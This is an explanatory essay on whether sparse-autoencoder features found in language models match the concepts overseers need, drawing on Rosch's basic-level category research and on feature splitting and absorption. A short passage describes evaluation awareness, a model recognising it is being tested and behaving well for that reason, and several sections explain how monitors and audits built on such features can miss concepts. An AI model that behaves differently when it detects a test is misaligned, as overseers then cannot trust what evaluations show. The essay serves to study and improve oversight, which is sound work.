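# Do the Features Found by Dictionary Learning Match the Concepts People Need to Oversee AI?

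## What are learned features, and how could they fail to match human concepts?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a data set as a sum of a few elements from a dictionary, a much larger collection learned from the data. Neuroscientists applied the idea to natural images in the 1990s. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to the internal activity of large language models, mostly with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each element of the dictionary is a learned feature, also called a latent or an atom. Ideally, each feature responds to a single recognisable thing, such as legal boilerplate or flattery.

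People who supervise AI systems hope to use learned features as a readable index of what a model is processing, so they need features they can name, search for and trust. How well do the features that dictionary learning finds match the concepts these people need, and what determines how broad or narrow those features are? Where the match is poor, what problems does that cause, and which remedies work?

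### Activations and directions

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. A list of 512 numbers specifies a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Inputs that produce similar activity are close together in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each point by how far it lies along thousands of directions at once.

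In many layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron. Reading these neurons one at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

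Directions have worked better than neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here each v is the direction of one concept and each a is how strongly that concept is present. We can measure how much "dog" a vector contains by projecting it onto the dog direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man".

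Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can describe. The weak version has a good deal of support, although Lee and colleagues say it is too loose to falsify easily. The evidence roughly supports treating the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

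### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions can contain only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more than 512 features. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks do this.

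Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example of three features represented in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length one in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so the projection of any one onto another is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting the resulting point onto the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If two features are present, each with strength 1, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves both features at half strength. If all three are equally present, they cancel, and the point is at the origin, just as it would be if none were present.

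The scheme works as long as few features are present at once. This condition, called sparsity, is plausible for most concepts. For example, most sentences do not mention dogs. But superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition.

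An underlying feature is a property that the model itself represents. Nobody has a list of these features for any large model. Dictionary learning is an attempt to estimate them from the model's activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher first runs the language model on a large body of text and records the activation vectors at one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors. The SAE then processes each vector x in two steps, and a loss scores the result. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, shown below in slightly simplified notation.

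1. The encoder computes one activation for each learned feature. For feature i it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ). After training, most of these activations are zero on any given token.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector. Each learned feature has a direction dᵢ, usually fixed at length one, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the activations: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.
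3. The loss measures how badly this went: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make L small on average.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the total activation. Raising λ strengthens this penalty, which leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate.

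The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are plainly present. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Their SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Barez and colleagues report that values of k between 32 and 150 are common.

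The researcher chooses the dictionary size n and sets the sparsity through λ or k. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 learned features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Money and hardware affect the choice as much as theory does. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a research note from the interpretability company Goodfire, identifies GPU memory as the limit on dictionary size and describes ways to fit 1,048,576 features on a single GPU.

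An SAE's width and k, the number of features it activates per token, both affect whether its features are useful. Gao and colleagues observe in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each region of the space its own feature, yet have no interesting structure. A dictionary can therefore score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity and still be useless. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE mixes correlated underlying features together when k is either too low or too high.

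Dictionary learning trains on unlabeled activation vectors, and neither term of its loss refers to dogs, deception or any other human concept. Any match with human concepts has to arise indirectly, from the model having learned from text people wrote, and from whatever overlap exists between the concepts people think in and the features that reconstruct activations accurately with few active at a time.

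### Labels

Training gives each learned feature a direction, an activation on every input and an index number, but no name. To name a feature, researchers run the SAE over a large corpus and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. A person, or more often a language model, then writes a label, which is a short description of what the passages have in common. For instance, one feature of the GPT-4 dictionary was active on sentences like "My Dad wasn't perfect (are any of us?) but he loved us dearly", and got the label "humans have flaws".

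A common way to test a feature's label is to have a language model use the label to predict where the feature will fire, then compare the predictions with the real activations. Labels that are too broad can still score well on this test. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every instance of "stop" got a good score.

### Too broad, too narrow, or differently divided

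Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no natural description in human language. A learned feature can therefore be coherent but useless to someone looking for something specific. For example, someone may want to know when a text mentions a dog. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, the level at which people first name things, with "animal" above it and "labrador" below.

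Precision and recall measure how well a learned feature serves this person. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are correct, which here means they fall on dog passages. Recall is the share of true cases, here dog passages, on which the feature fires. Suppose 200 passages in a collection of texts mention an animal. Of these, 50 mention a dog, and 10 of those 50 mention a labrador.

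| What the learned feature fires on | Firings | Firings on dogs | Precision for "dog" | Recall for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labradors | 10 | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Animals | 200 | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| Household pets | 75 | 30 | 40% | 60% |
| Dogs, except labradors | 40 | 40 | 100% | 80% |

The labrador feature is too narrow to match the concept "dog". It fires only on dogs, but it misses four in five of them. The animal feature is too broad. It fires on every dog, but three quarters of the things it fires on are not dogs. The pet feature includes cats and rabbits and leaves out strays and sheepdogs, so neither category contains the other, and the feature produces both false positives and misses.

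Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Someone who finds the labrador feature can also look for the poodle and terrier features and combine them. This restores recall if the set is complete, though it may be hard to know whether it is. The animal feature alone can't distinguish dogs from cats unless dogs happen to activate it more strongly. In that case, raising the threshold for counting it as active would improve precision somewhat but usually reduce recall.

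The last row of the table is a subtler case. Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones (feature splitting). Sometimes the broad feature survives but no longer fires where a narrower one does (feature absorption). For example, a "dog" feature might not fire on labradors, and someone who checks only the inputs where it fires would miss the error.

Even when an SAE works correctly, its features may not match human concepts, because the model itself may use different categories than people do. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned from game records of the board game Othello. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to activations with known answers, to read the state of the board. The probes told white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.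 An SAE that faithfully recovered this network's features would presumably contain "mine" and "yours", and a person searching it for "black" would find nothing. Bricken and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models are not really composed of features, and that features are only a convenient description after the fact.

### What overseers do with features

Oversight through a model's internals covers three jobs, and a mismatch matters differently in each.

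The most routine oversight task is watching for a known behaviour. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built monitors that label the topic of every token a model writes, for uses such as noticing when a telecom company's billing assistant drifts into legal advice. The overseer knows the target and can collect examples, and so could train a probe directly. Mallagundla and Patel cite practitioner guidance against using an SAE in this situation, but in their own tests, monitors that read raw activations had to be several times larger to match the SAE-based ones. A mismatch in single features also matters less here than one might expect. Their monitors read 150 learned features at each of ten layers, and a classifier with that many inputs can identify a topic by combining features, none of which matches it alone.

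Searching for an unknown behaviour is harder, and it is closer to what SAEs are for. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no examples to train a probe on, only the dictionary and its labels. A dictionary can have 16 million labels, too many to read, so in practice the auditor searches them, usually with ordinary words like "dog". This search can easily miss a concept that the dictionary represents only as forty separate breeds, or only as part of "pets".

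The remaining job is checking an explanation of what a model did. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with an example, Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in a safety test, it matters whether it does so because it has recognised the test, and the transcript alone may not show this. One way to check such an explanation is to switch off the relevant learned feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the claim is that a model refused a request because it involved a dog. An auditor switches off the "dog" feature, and the model still refuses. If the request was about a labrador, and a separate labrador feature carried the information, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the dog had nothing to do with the refusal.

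## Which level of category do people prefer, and why?

Psychologists can partly explain why people prefer basic-level words such as "dog" to "animal" or "labrador". In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) observed that attributes cluster together. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than one with fur. They proposed that the basic level is the broadest level at which members of a category still share many attributes, and they tested this idea in twelve experiments.

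### Rosch's experiments

In the first experiment, 200 students wrote down the attributes of objects from nine hierarchies, each with three levels (for example furniture, chair and kitchen chair). The researchers showed each category name to 20 students and kept only the attributes that at least six of those students listed. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the average number of shared attributes at each level for six of the hierarchies.

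| Hierarchy | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (chair, kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool (hammer, claw hammer) | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle (car, sports car) | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree (maple, sugar maple) | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish (trout, rainbow trout) | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird (sparrow, song sparrow) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The lists contained no attributes shared by all furniture, but an average of seven for a chair, a table or a lamp. Categories one level more specific added few attributes, although vehicles are a partial exception.

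For living things, the basic level was more general than Rosch and colleagues had expected. They had treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as top-level categories because anthropologists who studied folk names for plants had put the basic level at the genus, such as maple or oak. But the students they tested gave 14 attributes for "bird" and only about two more for a particular kind, such as a sparrow. These city dwellers treated "tree" and "bird" as basic categories like "chair", and "maple" and "sparrow" as more specific ones like "kitchen chair". The basic level can fall at different ranks in the biological classification. "Dog" is basic for most English speakers even though dogs are a single species and birds are a whole class of animals. Rosch and colleagues thought this was because people know more about mammals than about other animals.

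Other students described each muscle movement they make when using the same objects. They agreed on one movement for furniture in general (scanning it with the eyes), about 12 for an item such as a chair, and about 12 for narrower kinds of that item.

To compare shapes without relying on words, the researchers traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, scaled them to the same size and measured how much pairs of them overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects of the same basic kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more than objects that shared only a broad category, such as a shirt and a shoe. Objects from a narrower category, such as two dress shirts, usually overlapped even more, but this second increase was always smaller than the first. The researchers also averaged pairs of outlines into single drawings and showed them to students. When both objects were of the same basic kind, students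 could name it 78% of the time. When the objects were of different kinds and neither was recognisable in the drawing, students did no better than chance at saying whether it showed furniture, clothing or something else.

People also matched names to pictures fastest at the basic level. Forty-five students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a broader name and 659 for a narrower one. When students could name pictures however they liked, they used the basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 cases. They did so even when the pile contained two kinds of chair and "chair" didn't distinguish them. Word frequency doesn't explain this preference, because the broader name was the more common word in nine of the 15 cases that Rosch and colleagues could check.

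Young children showed the preference too. Given three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the answer was, for example, two cats, but 55% of the time when it was a cat and a dog. American Sign Language also had consistent signs for 90% of the basic-level categories outside the tree, fish and bird hierarchies, compared with 33% of the broader categories and 8% of the narrower ones.

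These measures agree well, but they don't show why people prefer the basic level. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, argue that people coin short words early for the most useful categories. The words themselves might instead make these categories easy, since basic-level names in English tend to be short and children learn them early. Corter and Gluck's best evidence against this comes from experiments with invented objects and names, where people still learn or recognise one level faster than the others even though name length and familiarity can't matter.

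### Why cue validity doesn't pick out the middle

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level through cue validity, P(C|f), the probability that an object with attribute f belongs to category C.

Suppose a population has eight animals: two labradors, two poodles, two robins and two sparrows. All eight breathe. Only the dogs have fur and bark, only the birds have feathers and a beak, and each of the four kinds has one attribute of its own. Barking is a perfect cue to "dog", so P(dog | barks) = 1. Half of the animals that bark are poodles, so P(labrador | barks) is only 1/2. But every dog is an animal, so P(animal | barks) is also 1. For any attribute, the cue validity for a broader category is never lower than that for a narrower one inside it. Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity therefore can't explain why people prefer the middle of the hierarchy, and Corter and Gluck accept this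 objection.

Rosch and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a true probability would behave like this, and proposed instead to add up the cue validities of the attributes that a category's members have in common. For the eight animals, this gives 1 for "animal", 2.5 for "dog" and 2.25 for "labrador", so the middle level scores highest. But it beats "animal" only because the eight animals share just one attribute. The result therefore depends on the requirement that members share an attribute, which concerns P(f|C), the probability of the attribute given the category.

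Category validity, P(f|C), has the opposite problem when used alone. It favors the narrowest categories, because their members generally vary least. A robin, for example, is more likely to fly than a bird is, because some birds can't. A good measure therefore has to balance category validity against cue validity. Jones (1983) multiplied the two. When Corter and Gluck computed this product for nine of Rosch's basic categories, the superordinate category scored highest in seven cases.

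### Category utility

Corter and Gluck measure how useful a category is by how much it helps you guess an object's attributes. For example, you can guess a hidden object's attributes better once someone tells you it is a dog. They call the size of this improvement category utility.

Suppose you know how common each attribute is, and guess "yes" with that frequency. (This isn't the best strategy, but experiments suggest it is close to what people do.) You then correctly guess that an attribute is present with probability P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². Once you know the category, the probability becomes P(f|C)². You only get this help when the object belongs to the category, so the improvement has to be multiplied by how common the category is:

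CU(C) = P(C) × [Σ P(f|C)² − Σ P(f)²]

In the version used here, the sums run over both values of every attribute, so "barks" and "doesn't bark" both count. Half of the eight animals bark, so without knowing the category, you guess this attribute correctly with probability (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. If you know the animal is a dog, you are always right, a gain of 0.5. An attribute that only labradors have is present in a quarter of the animals, so you guess it correctly with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. Half of the dogs have it, so if you know only that the animal is a dog, that probability falls to 0.5. The full calculation follows.

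| Attributes | Score with no category | Score if "dog" | Score if "labrador" | Total gain, "dog" | Total gain, "labrador" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of dogs | 0.5 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of birds | 0.5 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of labradors, 1 of poodles | 0.625 each | 0.5 each | 1 each | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 of robins, 1 of sparrows | 0.625 each | 1 each | 1 each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
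| Sum of gains | | | | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Share of the population, P(C) | | | | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Category utility | | | | 1.25 | 0.875 |

You learn more about an animal from hearing "Labrador" than from hearing "dog" (3.5 versus 2.5), but "Labrador" applies to half as many animals. "Animal" has a utility of 0 because everything in this population is an animal, so you learn nothing from hearing the word.

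"Animal" scored zero only because the example contained nothing but animals. If we add eight pieces of furniture, with their own hierarchy and nine attributes arranged in the same way, the utilities become 1.125 for "animal", 1.188 for "dog" and 0.719 for "labrador". The middle level is still the best, but only barely. If all the animals share a second attribute, and all the furniture shares a second attribute of its own, "animal" overtakes "dog" by 1.625 to 1.438. The best level therefore depends on what else is in the population as well as on the category itself.

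Corter and Gluck found the same problem with real data. They used the attributes that Rosch's students had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. When they analysed each hierarchy on its own, category utility was highest at the basic level for all nine basic categories. When they added an imaginary contrasting hierarchy, as above, this held for only five of the nine, and for none of the fruits. They argue that this test was unfair because it assumed that fruit shares no attributes with its contrast category. When they let the two share a couple of attributes, such as sweetness, category utility was again highest at the basic level for two of the three fruits. This defence is reasonable, but it also shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing the background.

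The experiments with invented categories are more convincing because the experimenters controlled every attribute. Murphy and Smith (1982) taught people names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools, then timed them as they checked whether a drawing matched a name. Category utility was 0.47 at the middle level, where people took 678 milliseconds, 0.30 at the bottom, where they took 723, and 0.31 at the top, where they took 879. It was therefore highest at the fastest level, but nearly equal at the other two, even though their times differed by 156 milliseconds. Hoffmann and Ziessler (1983) built three hierarchies in which people found the top, middle and bottom level easiest, respectively. Category utility was highest at the easiest level in two of them, and tied in the one where the top was easiest. The basic level, which is the one people prefer, can therefore be the broadest or the narrowest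 in a hierarchy as well as the middle one, depending on how attributes are distributed.

Corter and Gluck acknowledge that their theory gives every attribute the same weight, although some are far more noticeable than others, and that it ignores correlations between attributes, to which people are sensitive. They offer it to explain which categories are worth having, not how anyone learns them. More recently, *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) has turned the idea into a model of learning, in which people form the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of their experiences. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Corter and Gluck had already shown that categories rank almost the same when the logarithms of information theory replace their squared probabilities.

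A more basic problem is that somebody has to supply the list of attributes. Murphy and Medin (1985) objected that a category holds together partly because people have theories about why its features go together. Corter and Gluck answer that people can learn categories without such theories, as participants do in the experiments with invented objects. But Corter and Gluck accept that theories may determine which attributes enter the calculation.

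### How the preferred level moves

If the preferred level depends on attributes, people who know more attributes should prefer a different level. Rosch and colleagues saw a hint of this in one participant, a former airplane mechanic. Most people listed few attributes for airplanes, but he listed many, described different movements for different engines, and pictured planes from underneath.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the idea on 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's subject. When listing attributes in their novice subject, participants added many for "dog" or "bird" but few for narrower categories such as "beagle" or "robin". In their own subject, they added about as many at the narrower level as at the basic one.

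The bird and dog experts also named pictures as quickly as they could. Bird experts gave the specific name for 74% of the birds, and dog experts gave it for 40% of the dogs. Outside their own subject, the two groups together used specific names only 21% of the time. The same pattern appeared when they had to confirm that a picture matched a name.

| | "Robin" or "beagle" level | "Bird" or "dog" level | "Animal" |
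|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts looking at birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
| Bird experts looking at dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |
| Dog experts looking at dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Dog experts looking at birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |

Expertise made people about as fast at the narrow level as at the basic level, but not clearly faster. Tanaka and Taylor conclude that experts gain ready access to a second level, while the basic level stays where it was because "dog" is still the broadest category whose members look alike. Category utility shifts in a similar way. If each kind in the eight-animal example has four attributes of its own instead of one, "dog" and "labrador" tie at 2.0. With five, "labrador" leads by 2.375 to 2.25. The real experts needed fewer extra attributes than this for the two levels to tie, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

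The two groups of experts also differed. Tanaka and Taylor point out that birdwatchers spend their time telling species apart, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Knowing a lot about a subject seems to matter less than having to make particular distinctions in it. This could apply on a small scale too, since they suspect that a collie owner says "collie" for collies and "dog" for all other dogs.

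Even novices prefer a narrower level for unusual members of a category. Tanaka and Taylor cite experiments by Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and by Murphy and Brownell (1985) in which people classified such things faster at the narrower level. For example, people recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird. The usual explanation is that a category is easy to use when it is both specific and distinctive. "Robin" and "penguin" are both specific, but penguins look much less like other birds than robins do. Context also matters. Murphy and Wisniewski (1989) found that people can apply a broad category such as furniture as quickly as a basic one when they see the object in a suitable scene.

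Culture also affects which level people prefer. Among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, Dougherty (1978) found that people identify common plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree", and Stross (1973) found that children there learn the names at that level first. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that farming makes the finer distinctions useful. Differences in knowledge may also explain why Rosch's results disagree with those of the anthropologists. Rosch and colleagues thought it likely that trees and birds have two possible basic levels, and that their students didn't know enough to use the lower one. They think the many single English words at that level, such as "oak", "trout" and "sparrow", suggest that English speakers once knew enough to use it.

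People also make categories that don't follow clusters of attributes. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". A lamp, a bicycle and a box of records have little in common except that their owner wants to sell them. Barsalou found that such categories are much less established in memory than "fruit" or "furniture". The garage-sale category would have a category utility close to zero if one counted only ordinary attributes, but it is what a person needs when preparing for the sale. If the same goal comes up often, the category can become familiar. Some categories in AI oversight look like this. The topics that a telecom company's billing assistant should avoid might include legal advice, medical advice and gossip about competitors, which belong together only because the company doesn't want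 the assistant to discuss them.

### Categories without sharp edges

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, argued that membership in many natural categories comes in degrees. A chair is a better example of furniture than a rug is, and people are quicker to confirm that good examples belong. The discussion so far has followed the traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, that a category has a set of defining features and everything that has them is a full and equal member.

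Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family resemblances*, connected these degrees of typicality to the same clusters of attributes that produce the basic level. They had people list attributes for 20 members of each of six broad categories. Almost no attribute was true of all 20, but the five most typical members of each category had many in common. Typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories. In the 1976 attribute lists, students and judges agreed on attributes of "bird", such as flying, that some birds lack, presumably because they were thinking of a typical bird.

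Even one person can give different answers at different times about whether a borderline item belongs to a category. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then repeated the task in a later session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers in the second session.

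This complicates the use of precision and recall to judge a learned feature, because both measures require someone to decide which passages are true cases. If people can't agree on whether bookends are furniture, then a "furniture" feature isn't clearly wrong whether or not it fires on bookends. A perfect score would only mean that the feature matched one person's answers on one day. A more informative test would check whether a feature is reliable on typical cases and ambiguous in roughly the cases where people are unsure.

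### Does any of this apply to "deception"?

Almost all of the evidence above concerns things people can see and pick up. Rosch and colleagues explicitly limited their claims to concrete objects, and named causality and democracy as concepts to which shape and movement don't apply. Even a physical object can be a problem if its use is abstract, since how you hold a cheque has nothing to do with what it is for.

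Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, found that the attributes people list at the basic level are often parts, such as legs, handles and beaks. Parts give an object its shape and largely determine how people use it. That would explain why Rosch's measures of attributes, movements and outlines all agree, since they all depend on the same parts. "Deception" has no parts in this sense. Most of the twelve experiments used pictures or bodily movements, so they couldn't be repeated with it in anything like their original form.

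Some of the framework does extend beyond objects. Tanaka and Taylor note that the basic level can cover emotions and personality traits if it is defined by psychological preference rather than shape. They cite Shaver and colleagues (1987) on emotions and John, Hampson and Goldberg (1990) on traits. Rosch and colleagues also expected their most general principle, that categories form so as to be as different from one another as possible, to hold beyond objects.

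But one study of professional categories found the opposite of what research on birdwatchers would suggest. Murphy and Wright (1984) compared the categories that clinical psychologists, child counsellors and undergraduates use for psychological problems, and found that the experts' categories were less distinct from one another than the novices'. Learning more about birds adds attributes that distinguish one species from another, but learning more about psychological problems may reveal how much the diagnoses have in common. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that either abstract categories have a different structure or the bird and dog categories in their own study happened to be unusually distinctive, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which.

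Category utility could be applied to deception, since the formula requires only a list of attributes and their frequencies, but it would be difficult to agree on the list. Two candidates are that the speaker believes what they say is false, and that they want the listener to believe it. Neither is visible the way feathers are, and people may disagree about whether either is present. They may also disagree about which narrower categories to compare, such as white lies, bluffing, flattery and misleading omissions. The evidence on traits and emotions makes it plausible that people have a preferred level for deception, but doesn't establish which level it is.

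For learned features, this research is therefore more useful as a way to find a usable level than as evidence for any particular level. A student calls an animal a "bird" and a birdwatcher calls the same animal a "robin", and both are correct. Similarly, a label that suits someone skimming a dictionary for anything suspicious may be too coarse for a fraud specialist, who distinguishes kinds of deception that the first reader would group together. Rosch's simplest methods would still work here. Researchers could ask the people who will use the features what they call a set of examples and which attributes they think the examples share, then time how quickly they can tell whether a label fits.

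## How do dictionary size and sparsity make learned features broader or narrower?

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different sizes. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes binary data such as images as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place: one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. It did not keep the broad feature alongside these, whereas someone who learns the names of breeds still uses the word "dog".

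Splitting does little harm when people can find all the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE with one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". For some purposes, two such features are more useful than one. To count such splits, they trained a classifier on the best learned feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an extra feature as another piece whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.) Sparser SAEs split letters into more pieces.

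### Feature absorption

The same experiments found a problem that is harder to notice. First letters make a convenient test because nobody disputes whether "short" begins with S, as they might dispute whether bookends are furniture. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. They recorded the activation vector on that word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for the learned feature that best matched each probe, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on this family of models.

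None of the SAEs matched the probes, and the kind of error depended on sparsity. The first-letter features tended to be too narrow (high precision, low recall) when few features were active per token, and too broad (low precision, high recall) when many were. F1 scores were highest at roughly 25–50 active features per token in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings because the results varied from letter to letter.

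One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the S probe classified it correctly. A second feature, which responded to variants of the word "short", fired instead. This feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the S probe, about a fifth as much as the first feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first feature was on other words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

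To check that the model used this information, the researchers switched off each learned feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the S probe before switching it off, so the narrow feature had absorbed the broad one on this word.

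The researchers turned this procedure into a measure of how often absorption happens:

1. Find the learned feature for a letter, or the set of features if it has split.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these features are silent.
3. On each such word, find the learned feature whose removal most reduces the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect is much larger than that of any other feature.
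5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small models. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35, so absorption alone made the first-letter features miss about a third of the words. This is probably an underestimate, because the measure excludes cases where the broad feature fires weakly or where several narrow features share the absorbed information. The measure also can't be used in the last third of the model, where the information about the letter has already moved to a later token.

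The rate for concepts that matter in oversight is less clear. Shi and colleagues note that the rates depend on the direction of the trained probe, which may differ from the direction the model itself uses. First letters are also an extreme case, because each one covers hundreds or thousands of words, many of which have their own learned feature. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that first-letter tests are useless for judging absorption in specialised subjects.

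### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are underlying features with perpendicular directions of length one, and one dog in five is a labrador. The vector for a labrador is the sum of the two directions, while the vector for any other dog is just the "dog" direction.

If the SAE has a separate learned feature for each direction, it uses 1 unit of activation for an ordinary dog and 2 for a labrador, so the average per dog is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

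Suppose the "labrador" feature instead points halfway between the two directions. A labrador's vector lies along this direction and has length √2, or about 1.41, so the "labrador" feature can reconstruct it alone with an activation of 1.41, while "dog" stays at zero. The average total activation falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 1.08. Both arrangements reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so the second has the lower loss even if the sparsity penalty is tiny.

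The encoder does this by subtracting "labrador" from "dog". An ordinary dog gives the "dog" feature an activation of 1, and a labrador gives it 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss also falls at every stage between no absorption and full absorption. In their notation, δ is the share of "dog" that the "labrador" feature has absorbed. Their proof allows feature directions of any length, so full absorption lowers the average to 1.0. The table below keeps the directions at length one, as most SAEs do.

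| Share absorbed (δ) | "Dog" activation on a labrador | "Labrador" activation on a labrador | Average total per dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.08 |

Training adjusts the SAE in small steps that lower the loss, so it can move the SAE from the first row to the last. This reduces activation by only a tenth, but the "dog" feature then fails to activate on 20% of dogs.

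Limiting an SAE to k active features similarly encourages absorption. Representing a labrador uses two of the k features if "dog" and "labrador" are separate, but only one if "labrador" absorbs "dog", which leaves room for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

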